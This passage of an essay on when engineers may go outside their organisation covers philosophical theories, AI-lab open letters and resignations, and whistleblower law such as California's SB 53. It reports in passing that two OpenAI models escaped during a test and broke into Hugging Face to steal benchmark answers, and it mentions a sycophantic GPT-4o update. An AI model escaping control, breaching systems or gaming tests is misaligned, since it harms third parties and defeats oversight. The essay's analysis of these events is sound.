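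No public account of these two delays credits an individual who spoke up. Someone may have done so, or the evaluations alone may have been enough to cause the delays, but outsiders can't tell which.

A company that heeds some concerns can still lose the confidence of the people who raise them. On 3 October, five days after the GPT-6.1 Astra announcement, David Robinson published an essay in *The Atlantic* calling OpenAI's culture "broken". Robinson had worked on safety at OpenAI and was leaving after three and a half years at the company. He wanted AI developers to adopt standards like those for nuclear power plants. WWNC's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) also reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models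 until it had more safeguards.

Companies also choose which of their successes to announce, which creates the opposite bias to the one in accident reports. AI companies could correct for both by publishing how many concerns staff raised before each release, how many led to a change or a delay, and how many of the people who raised them were still at the company a year later. This wouldn't require describing any individual concern, though in a small team even the totals might identify someone.

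## When is an engineer justified in going outside the organisation?

When managers have heard an engineer's concern and rejected it, the engineer can accept the decision, leave, or take the concern to a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public. Going outside may save lives, but it can also expose secrets the engineer promised to keep, and the engineer may be wrong. The codes of ethics don't specify exactly when it is justified. Richard De George and Michael Davis have both proposed conditions, but they disagree about where the duty to go outside comes from.

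### De George's conditions

De George proposed his conditions in 1981, in an article about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. The Pinto complied with the federal safety standards in force when Ford launched it, so Ford's engineers had no violation of those standards to report.

Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces the original wording. As a rule of thumb, De George says, engineers may go public about a product's safety if three conditions hold:

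1. The product will do "serious and considerable" harm.
2. They have made their concerns known to their superiors.
3. If their immediate superiors gave them no satisfaction, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

They have a duty to go public only if two more hold:

4. They have documented evidence that would convince "a reasonable, impartial observer" that they are right and the company's policy is wrong.
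5. There is strong evidence that going public "will in fact prevent" the harm.

The second and third conditions give the company a chance to fix the problem before outsiders hear of it. The fourth and fifth mean that engineers don't have to sacrifice their careers for a weak or hopeless case. An engineer with a reasonable but unproven fear, whose board has refused to act, may therefore go outside the company but doesn't have to.

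TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *Dealing with Ethical Dilemmas in Professional Engineering* gives a later version in which the duty applies more often. The engineer needs evidence of being right about the threat, but only "good reason to believe" that disclosure will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost. This is more realistic, since hardly anyone could have strong evidence beforehand that a newspaper article will stop a product.

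The third condition, exhausting internal channels, is hard to meet when a release is close. A board may take weeks to reply, but OpenAI rolled out its flattering GPT-4o update in two days. It seems fair to count the channels as exhausted once the engineer has tried every one that could change the decision in time.

*Ethics and the organizational person* defends the spirit of De George's approach, but accepts that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions will settle every case. It also argues that engineers have no greater duty to protect the public than any other employee in the same position. If so, the people at OpenAI who reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account had the same duties as an engineer would have had.

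### Davis's rival theory

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argues that theories like De George's do not fit what people know about actual whistleblowers. He has three objections:

- De George treats whistleblowing as a way of rescuing other people from harm. People usually have a duty to rescue strangers only when it costs them little, and whistleblowers often pay heavily.
- Many whistleblowers reveal fraud or deceit, which may not threaten anyone with the kind of harm De George had in mind.
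- Whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm, often because it has already happened. Under the fifth condition, most of them had no duty to speak.

On Davis's own theory, the duty to speak comes from the employee's part in a wrong. People who work voluntarily for an organisation must reveal what they learned through that work if they believe, correctly and with good reason, that the organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that their work will contribute to it unless they speak. The duty applies whether or not speaking will succeed. Personal sacrifice is less of an excuse than it is in a rescue, because people generally have to avoid doing wrong even when that requires a large sacrifice.

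Defenders of the older view reply that Davis misread both the theory and some of the cases. His third objection looks weak. If most disclosures fail, perhaps fewer people had a duty to make them than we tend to think, and those who made them anyway deserve admiration for doing more than they had to.

The complicity theory also leaves out people who know about a danger but had no part in creating it. An engineer on another project who reads the test results has contributed nothing to the danger, so under the theory that engineer has no duty to speak, even if nobody else will. De George's theory covers this engineer, because in it the duty depends on the harm and on what disclosure could achieve.

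### What a certificate changes

Neither philosopher requires anyone to have broken a rule. But a certificate or a set of passed tests is evidence against the engineer's concern, which makes De George's fourth condition harder to meet.

Certification makes going outside the organisation harder to justify, but how much harder depends on what the certifier examined. Suppose an impartial observer initially gives the engineer a 50% chance of being right about a hazard. If the certifier looked for that hazard, would have found it 90% of the time, and never reports hazards that aren't there, a pass should lower the observer's estimate to about 9%. If nobody looked for the hazard, the estimate should stay at 50%.

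The engineer's most useful document may therefore be a record of evidence the certifier never saw. For example, Boeing apparently never shared its record of the ten-second result with the FAA. An engineer could have used that record to show an outsider why the certificate was weak evidence about pilots' reactions.

Davis's theory makes the certificate less important but requires a serious moral wrong, and a gap in a specification is often just a mistake. The Boeing engineers who asked about MCAS in 2015 and 2016 got answers that their colleagues may well have believed. Neither theory would have justified them in going to the press at that point, because they had barely used the routes inside Boeing and had little reason to suspect wrongdoing. Meta's chatbot standards fit Davis's theory better, because a contractor who followed them and approved a romantic reply to a child contributed directly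 to a wrong.

### Boisjoly before and after the launch

Davis tests his theory on the case of Roger Boisjoly, who argued against the Challenger launch inside Morton Thiokol until his managers overruled him. After the accident, Boisjoly testified to the Rogers Commission and gave it copies of his memos.

On the night before the Challenger launch, the danger was grave and Boisjoly's superiors knew what he thought. He could hardly have reached the company's board in the roughly twelve hours left, but he had tried the channels that could still have worked. So it would have been permissible for him to phone someone at NASA more senior than the managers on the call.

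Under De George's theory, Boisjoly probably had no duty to go outside the organisation. His evidence about the effects of cold was incomplete, so an impartial observer might have sided with the managers. His chance of success also depended on whom he told. The launch director's later testimony suggests that a call to him might have worked, but a journalist who heard the story at midnight probably could not have stopped the launch.

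Under Davis's theory, there is a stronger case that Boisjoly should have gone outside the organisation that night. He had worked on the seals, and he could reasonably have thought it seriously wrong to risk seven lives to please a customer. But he had also refused to support the launch, so it is hard to say how responsible he still was for that wrong.

Boisjoly testified after the crew had died, so his testimony could not prevent the harm he had predicted. Davis uses it as an example of whistleblowing that the older theory can't explain. De George could answer that other shuttles had the same joint and that the commission would recommend what to change. By then Boisjoly had documents that would convince almost anyone, so he arguably met all five conditions with respect to the next accident.

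Preventing harm is a weaker reason for an engineer to speak out once someone else has done so. Allan McDonald was also telling the commission about the argument over the Challenger launch, so Boisjoly's testimony was less necessary for preventing another accident. On Davis's theory it still mattered that Boisjoly spoke, because his silence would have helped leave the commission with an incomplete account of his own work.

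### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful people with good motives may disclose too much if each decides alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any member of a group can act alone in a way that affects everybody. The most enthusiastic member then determines whether the group is affected, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated the benefits. One of their examples is the release of rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have released rabbits there and had not, but the landowner Thomas Austin did, reportedly because he thought a few "could do little harm".

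If N people each have an independent chance p of wrongly judging the step to be right, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose that twelve employees know a secret and that publishing it would do more harm than good. If each independently has a 5% chance of thinking otherwise, the chance that somebody publishes it is about 46%. Colleagues who read the same data tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers that chance. If all twelve always judged alike, it would be 5%.

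Talking to the others is the simplest remedy, because they may know something that settles the matter. If they still disagree, Bostrom and colleagues suggest following the majority, or deferring to laws and institutions that decide for the group. Someone who can't consult anyone can set a higher bar for acting. In one of their models, a person in a group of four should act only if the benefit seems larger than the typical error in such estimates.

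One objection to deferring to the group is based on Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. One reply is to imagine a vote that includes the public. Another is that a group may already be biased against acting alone, in which case more deference would make things worse. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further in defending people who act without permission, and complains that some people bring up the curse mainly to stop others from doing things.

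Engineers do have a bias towards silence, because they fear punishment and each may leave it to somebody else to speak. The table uses invented figures to compare this bias with the bias towards disclosure in a group of twelve people. Each person has a 5% chance of favouring disclosure when it would be wrong and a 50% chance when it would be right. "Fear" means that nine in ten of those who favour disclosure keep quiet anyway. In the last column, each of them also needs the agreement of a different outside colleague, who judges independently and is just as likely to be mistaken.

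| Situation | Chance that someone discloses, acting alone | Chance if a colleague must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is wrong, no fear | 46% | 3% |
| Disclosure is wrong, fear | 6% | 0.3% |
| Disclosure is right, no fear | Over 99.9% | 97% |
| Disclosure is right, fear | 46% | 26% |

When engineers are not afraid, asking a colleague first prevents most mistaken disclosures and blocks almost no justified ones. When they are afraid, mistaken disclosures are already rare, and requiring this step blocks nearly half of the justified disclosures that would still have happened. An engineer should still normally ask someone, since a colleague who agrees may also be willing to sign. But silence from eleven colleagues is weak evidence that they think disclosure is wrong, unless the engineer has asked them privately.

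### Regulator, press or resignation

Reporting to a regulator avoids much of the unilateralist's curse, the danger that when several people could each act alone, the one who misjudges the situation will. A regulator can check the facts, ask the company for its side and drop the matter if the engineer is mistaken, whereas a public disclosure can't be undone. De George meant his conditions to apply to public disclosure, and applying all of them to a confidential report would be too strict. A reasonable belief in a serious danger, and an attempt to resolve it internally if there is time, should usually be enough. An engineer who meets these conditions may still lack legal protection.

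Reporting a concern to a regulator depends on having one that can act. Arizona had no process for checking companies' safety statements about their test cars. *'Gambling with our lives'*, a September 2026 CNN story carried by KSL, describes American AI companies as more or less responsible for policing themselves. If no authority can stop the harm, the case for telling the public is stronger.

An engineer needs the strongest evidence before publishing undisclosed facts, because a mistake can hurt innocent people and publication cannot be undone. De George's three conditions for permissible whistleblowing barely address evidence. The unilateralist's curse is a good reason to add an evidence requirement close to his fourth condition, at least where the facts could do damage.

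An engineer who resigns publicly over a company's policy may reveal no secrets. Readers can judge the argument for themselves, so the engineer doesn't need documents or a prior appeal to the board. But readers will give an insider's opinion extra weight, so the engineer should say which statements rest on inside knowledge and which are predictions an outsider could make equally well.

### The open letters

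In June 2024, thirteen people signed an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports that the signatories alleged AI companies had retaliated against people who spoke out about safety. They asked companies to set up anonymous channels for concerns about risk and not to punish employees who went public after those channels had failed, a sequence similar to De George's third condition. They were mostly asking for the freedom to disclose information rather than disclosing it. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later that year, though it may have had reasons other than the letter.

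The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* had far more support and made a different request. Nearly 1,400 AI company employees signed it, according to KSL. The signatories warned that AI companies might soon automate their own research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that progress. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, so KSL overstates the text when it says that they wanted to slow AI down.

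The letter revealed no hidden facts. OpenAI itself had disclosed that summer's alarming news, that two of its models had escaped onto the internet during an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a benchmark. Signing the letter was not an act of defiance either, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed.

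*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work on such tools, and Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for them. By the first evening, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to a count that used employee numbers from LinkedIn. Some critics saw even preparations for a slowdown as a step towards international tyranny, while Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, thought the wording far too soft. Soares argued that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would fall, the authorities would close it immediately.

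The broad support probably made it easier for company leaders to discuss slowing down. By early October, Amodei had called for an industry slowdown and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed the plan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Nobody can separate the letter's effect from that of the Hugging Face breach, which came just before it.

### Coxon and Robinson

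On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

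Coxon mostly made arguments rather than disclosing inside information. The closest he came was his statement that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and KSL notes that such warnings were not new. A reply from Evan Hubinger, who still led alignment science at Anthropic, was more informative. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. He put the chance of AI killing all humans over the next decade at under 10%. He then clarified that, according to Anthropic's risk report, present models had little chance of gaining that much power.

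Anthropic replied that it had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" and built its models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Some sceptics think companies talk about such dangers to make their products seem powerful, but Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that his forecast was accurate.

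The resignation quickly drew political attention. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one piece of legislation. On 5 October, Coxon testified to New York's city council, which was considering several AI bills. According to AFP's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026), he said companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes".

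AFP calls Coxon a whistleblower, which fits loosely, since he warned of a danger but exposed little that was hidden. Davis's theory explains his decision to leave better than De George's does. Coxon had helped to build the systems he feared by working on pre-training, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities, and leaving ended his part in that work whether or not anyone listened to his warning.

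David Robinson, who said he had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, left the company in October and called its culture "broken" in *The Atlantic*. He argued that OpenAI's approach of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving safeguards "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). This argument applies directly to systems that pass their tests. Robinson thought the failures were growing as models became more capable, and cited the Hugging Face breach, which was already public.

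Constantin reports that OpenAI responded by saying it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. OpenAI announced its agreements with embedded assessors the next month, but may have been planning them before Robinson left. His judgement of the company's culture deserves some weight because of the job he did. It would deserve more if he had described a particular launch in which OpenAI took too little care, but he might have had to reveal confidential information to do so.

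### Confidentiality, security and colleagues

Two days before Robinson's essay, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken "the trust essential to our work". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) adds that the company had not revealed what they shared, and that early coverage included no statement from the researchers.

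Outsiders can't tell from this whether the researchers did anything wrong or whether the information concerned a danger. An outside safety group may understand a technical concern better than a regulator, but it can't order a company to act and may not store secrets securely. An embedded assessor with authorised access is usually a safer choice.

A promise of confidentiality is a real reason for silence, because companies can't work if every employee publishes whatever seems important. But it is a much stronger reason to withhold trade secrets and customers' data than to withhold evidence that a product will injure people. Delmas (2015) takes a similar view of state secrets in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*. She regards unauthorised leaks as a kind of political vigilantism, but thinks they are justifiable if the leaker acts with suitable restraint and exposes something the public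 ought to know and debate. For an engineer, restraint would mean releasing only the documents that show the danger.

Security can rule out publishing some details even when the public has a strong interest in the facts. Someone who knew exactly how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face could have told the public about the break-in without explaining the method, which other attackers might have copied. They could have shared the method with Hugging Face and the authorities, who needed it to repair the damage.

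Engineers also have obligations to their colleagues. A leak can bring suspicion on everyone who had access to a document, and the company may respond by letting fewer people see test results, which makes the next hazard harder to notice. Engineers can reduce this harm by describing decisions without naming junior colleagues, and by repeating what they were told in confidence only when they can't explain the danger without it. Robinson wrote that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", and aimed his criticism at how the company ran its launches.

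## What does the law protect when no rule has been broken?

The law can affect a dispute over a compliant but dangerous system in two ways. It may make the company pay for the harm, and it may stop the company from punishing an engineer who warned of it. Courts have long been willing to hold companies liable for harm even when they broke no safety rule. Whistleblower laws are often less generous to the engineer, because many protect a report only if it concerns something illegal. (None of this is legal advice. Some deadlines are short, such as 90 days under US aviation law, so an engineer who fears dismissal should see an employment lawyer early.)

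### Does compliance protect the company?

In March 1928 two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, lost two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed the forecasts that led other tugs to take shelter. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 a federal appeals court found the tugs unseaworthy and held their owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices, and that some precautions are so necessary that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". An industry's usual practice is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but not proof of it. An AI company could not excuse a missing test just by showing that its competitors had not run one either.

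In 1947, in a case about another barge, Hand proposed a formula for deciding which precautions a company must take. It is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. An engineer deciding whether to ask for a review can make almost the same comparison, though Hand's version assumes that the precaution would work.

US courts treat safety regulations much as Hand treated custom. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many state courts follow, a product that violates a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses, but a product that complies may still be defective. The Ford Pinto met the federal standards in force at its launch, but a California jury awarded a badly burned passenger about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive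 damages. The judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the result in 1981. In 2021, Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of the people killed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, although the FAA had certified the aircraft.

Some states give compliance more weight. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard that covered the risk. The injured person can overcome this presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government.

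In a few areas, federal law overrides state claims. In 2008 the US Supreme Court barred a lawsuit over a balloon catheter that had burst in a patient's artery, because the federal regulator had approved that device in detail before sale. In 2000 it barred a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. But in 2009 it allowed a claim about a drug's warning label, which the regulator had also approved, because the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning itself. A company's best defence is that regulators had already decided the question in dispute. AI companies can seldom use this defence, because Congress has set no general safety standard for AI models.

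The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whereas US courts are still working out whether a chatbot is one. Member states must apply the directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people must show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but they don't have to prove negligence. The harm can be a medically recognised psychological injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a company can meet every legal requirement and still be liable.

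The directive has a compliance defence, but it applies only if obeying a legal requirement caused the defect. A rule that merely permitted the design does not help the company. It can usually also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. An engineer's memo that described the defect before release would be strong evidence against that argument.

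Engineers can therefore tell their managers that passing tests will not end the company's liability, and that ignoring a written warning may increase it. This gives managers a reason to act on warnings, but also a reason to discourage people from writing them down.

### When the danger is lawful

US employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid. California's main whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. They can report it to a public body or to someone with authority inside the company. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this section does not protect employees who report a danger but no suspected violation.

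The AI company employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 complained about this gap. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says the risks they feared "weren't illegal yet".

### What SB 53 covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, fills part of the gap. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and its whistleblower provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*. The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, though others have probably passed the threshold since.

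*SB 53*, which GovBuddy reproduces in full, gives its special protection only to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include the theft of a model that leads to injury, a loss of control that kills someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. LawAI thinks the definition could cover anyone who works on information security or only part of a safety team, and that the courts may have to decide. The definition excludes contractors, and probably also the outside assessors who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, since they work for other organisations.

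A covered employee may report "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

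- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, as well as information that people could easily get elsewhere. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

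The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses such a danger, so an honest and reasonable mistake doesn't remove the protection. The law doesn't specify how likely a disaster must be for the risk to count as "material". If an engineer thinks there is a 2% chance that a model will help someone release a deadly pathogen, that would seem to be plenty when thousands of people could die.

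The law also limits who may receive the report. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee authorised to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside safety groups are not on the list. SB 53 would therefore not have protected the three OpenAI researchers who allegedly shared information with an outside organisation, even if the information had concerned a catastrophic danger.

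Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It probably means California's, since the law requires the Attorney General to send the state legislature an annual summary of employees' reports.

Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Covered employees can use this channel if they act in good faith, which is a lower standard than reasonable cause. LawAI notes that someone with an honest but weakly supported worry may therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under this part of the law if the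 company identifies and punishes them.

If a dispute reaches court, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Courts can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can make it pay the employee's legal fees if it loses.

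### Is SB 53 too narrow?

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and every employee. Amendments in early September 2025 removed protection for most of them, according to San Francisco Public Press. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the change, saying that companies feared for their trade secrets and that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly.

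That concern is legitimate, but other parts of the law already address it. The law protects reports only if they go to officials or to people inside the company. It exempts those reports from public records requests and requires officials to consider trade secrets before passing them on. These safeguards leave less reason to exclude an engineer just because catastrophic risk is not part of the job.

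The law requires reasonable cause, not proof. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported the early draft, therefore overstated the requirement when she said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause so much damage. The law also lets covered employees report a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, which contradicts San Francisco Public Press's report that employees have no protection until harm has occurred. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do involve actual harm, but that list determines which employees the law covers, not what they may report.

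The better criticism of SB 53 is that it limits the size and type of harm it covers. LawAI observes that New York's general whistleblower law can cover a serious danger to even one person. The definition in SB 53 requires a "single incident", so it might not cover a model that put hundreds of people at risk separately over several months.

Supporters can point out that SB 53 also helps employees outside the safety team. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. The older section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach. For this reason Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, welcome the law, but they object that it leaves individual employees, rather than companies, to report specific dangers.

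A protected report may still achieve little. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken a law. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue at which a company counts as large. Damages from the employee's lawsuit are therefore likely to deter retaliation more than the fine does.

### The GPT-4o testers under SB 53

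SB 53 did not exist when OpenAI's testers had vague doubts about the GPT-4o update. If it happened today, the law would probably not protect them. People who judge a chatbot's tone may not be responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. Even if they were, flattery is not one of the three kinds of behaviour in the definition. If a flattering model persuaded 60 people to stop taking prescribed medicine and they all died, the deaths would be separate incidents, and the model would not have attacked anyone or escaped control.

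SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its plan for catastrophic risks, but not the Model Spec, which is a separate document. If the testers looked for a breach of SB 53 instead, a departure from the Model Spec wouldn't by itself be one.

Section 1102.5 might still protect the tester. OpenAI tells the public that its models should not be sycophantic, so the tester might argue that releasing a flattering one would illegally mislead consumers. A court might not accept this argument, and the tester would need reasonable cause to believe it when raising the concern. An engineer who honestly suspects that a release would break a law should therefore say so in a sentence in the note to managers, next to the safety evidence.

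### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

A pending case may show how far this approach can go. Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on the chatbot Grok, sued xAI and its owner SpaceX in a California court on 9 June 2026. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) gives Kim's side, and its allegations are unproven.

Kim joined xAI in April 2024 and says he began complaining about the lack of safety resources that December. In January and July 2025 he warned that Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons. He also studied whether Grok treated racial groups differently, concluded that it did, and sent a report to xAI's legal department in August. On 12 September he updated Elon Musk on the project. Three days later Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and Kim's supervisor, dismissed him, shortly before Kim was due to present the work to the company's leaders. Kim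 alleges that Ba had said "AI safety is useless" and kept changing the reason for the dismissal.

The governor signed SB 53 two weeks after Kim lost his job, and its protections began more than three months after that. Kim's complaint does not rely on it. He claims retaliation under section 1102.5 and a related section, and dismissal contrary to public policy. He therefore has to present his safety concerns as reports of suspected lawbreaking, and some of the laws he cites suit this better than others:

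- A federal law restricts distributing information about explosives and weapons of mass destruction. The part Kim cites applies when the distributor knows that the recipient intends to use the information for a violent crime, and a chatbot company will rarely know that.
- A section of California's Government Code states that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI. The passage in the complaint reads more like a statement of policy than a duty on companies, so it may help Kim's public policy claim more than the others.
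- Consumer protection laws forbid companies to misrepresent their products. Kim says he believed that xAI was misleading people by presenting Grok as safe, unbiased and accurate.

The third argument seems the most promising for engineers in general, because it doesn't depend on an AI safety rule. A company may break consumer law if it tells customers a system is safe when it knows otherwise. But an engineer who says only that a system needs more tests has not clearly reported that the company made a false statement to customers.

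The complaint's clearest allegation of illegality is that Ba misrepresented a model in August 2025 to avoid testing that EU law required. The complaint doesn't say that Kim reported this, and section 1102.5 covers federal, state and local law, not European law.

If Kim had lost his job after SB 53 took effect, the law would have fitted his warnings about biological weapons fairly well. He had moved to the safety team full-time in July 2025 and was collecting data on catastrophic risks, so he was probably a covered employee. The law would not have covered his research on racial bias. xAI could have argued that any dismissal over his work was about that research and not the weapons warnings, so an engineer with two concerns may have protection for only one.

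xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). No public reply or ruling on the claims appears to have followed. Kim says that Dan Hendrycks, then xAI's safety adviser, opposed the dismissal on the day, which would make Hendrycks an important witness. xAI's lawyers could point out that Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Kim now heads.

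The reason for a dismissal is often hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

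### How other laws treat lawful dangers

| Law | Who has protection | Does it cover a danger that breaks no rule? |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | No |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic |
| New York's general law | Employees and some contractors | Yes, if the danger to the public is substantial and specific |
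| UK law | Workers, including agency staff and some contractors | Yes, if it is likely to endanger anyone's health or safety |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders and others | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of an EU rule |
| US aviation law | Employees of airlines, manufacturers and their suppliers | No |

The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 best suits a concern about a compliant system. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The Act doesn't require a broken rule or a minimum number of victims. A worker who meets these conditions is protected when telling the employer. A worker who goes to a regulator must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, and the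 conditions for telling a journalist are stricter still.

UK law protects workers only if they disclose information, and in 2018 the Court of Appeal held that a disclosure needs enough specific facts to be capable of showing the danger. A British tester would probably have no protection for saying only that a model felt off, but would have a good case after reporting that it had praised 6 of 20 dangerous plans.

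The EU's directive protects reports of breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety and transport. But its definition of a breach includes acts that defeat the "object or the purpose" of the rules, which may help an engineer whose company has found a loophole. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has also applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including foreseeable harm to public health. An engineer could report that nobody had assessed such a risk without showing that the model was dangerous. Ganz and Koch note that the EU's AI Office has opened a channel for these reports.

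In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, some of them until August 2028. A company cannot breach a duty that is not yet in force, so a delay would also narrow what engineers can report.

The same connection can help engineers under US aviation law. Railway workers may report any hazard. San Francisco Public Press says the same of aviation workers, but the aviation law covers only actual or alleged violations of federal safety rules and standards. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress explicitly extended that law to aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers in a 2020 act, which also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any failure they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic. An engineer who found a manufacturer withholding something like Boeing's ten-second result could therefore now report a violation.

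New safety duties for AI companies would similarly widen the legal protection for engineers who report dangers. In November 2026 California's governor proposed baseline safety standards for AI developers and mandatory third-party oversight, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). If the proposal becomes law, some dangers that are lawful today would become violations, and section 1102.5 would protect any employee who reported them.

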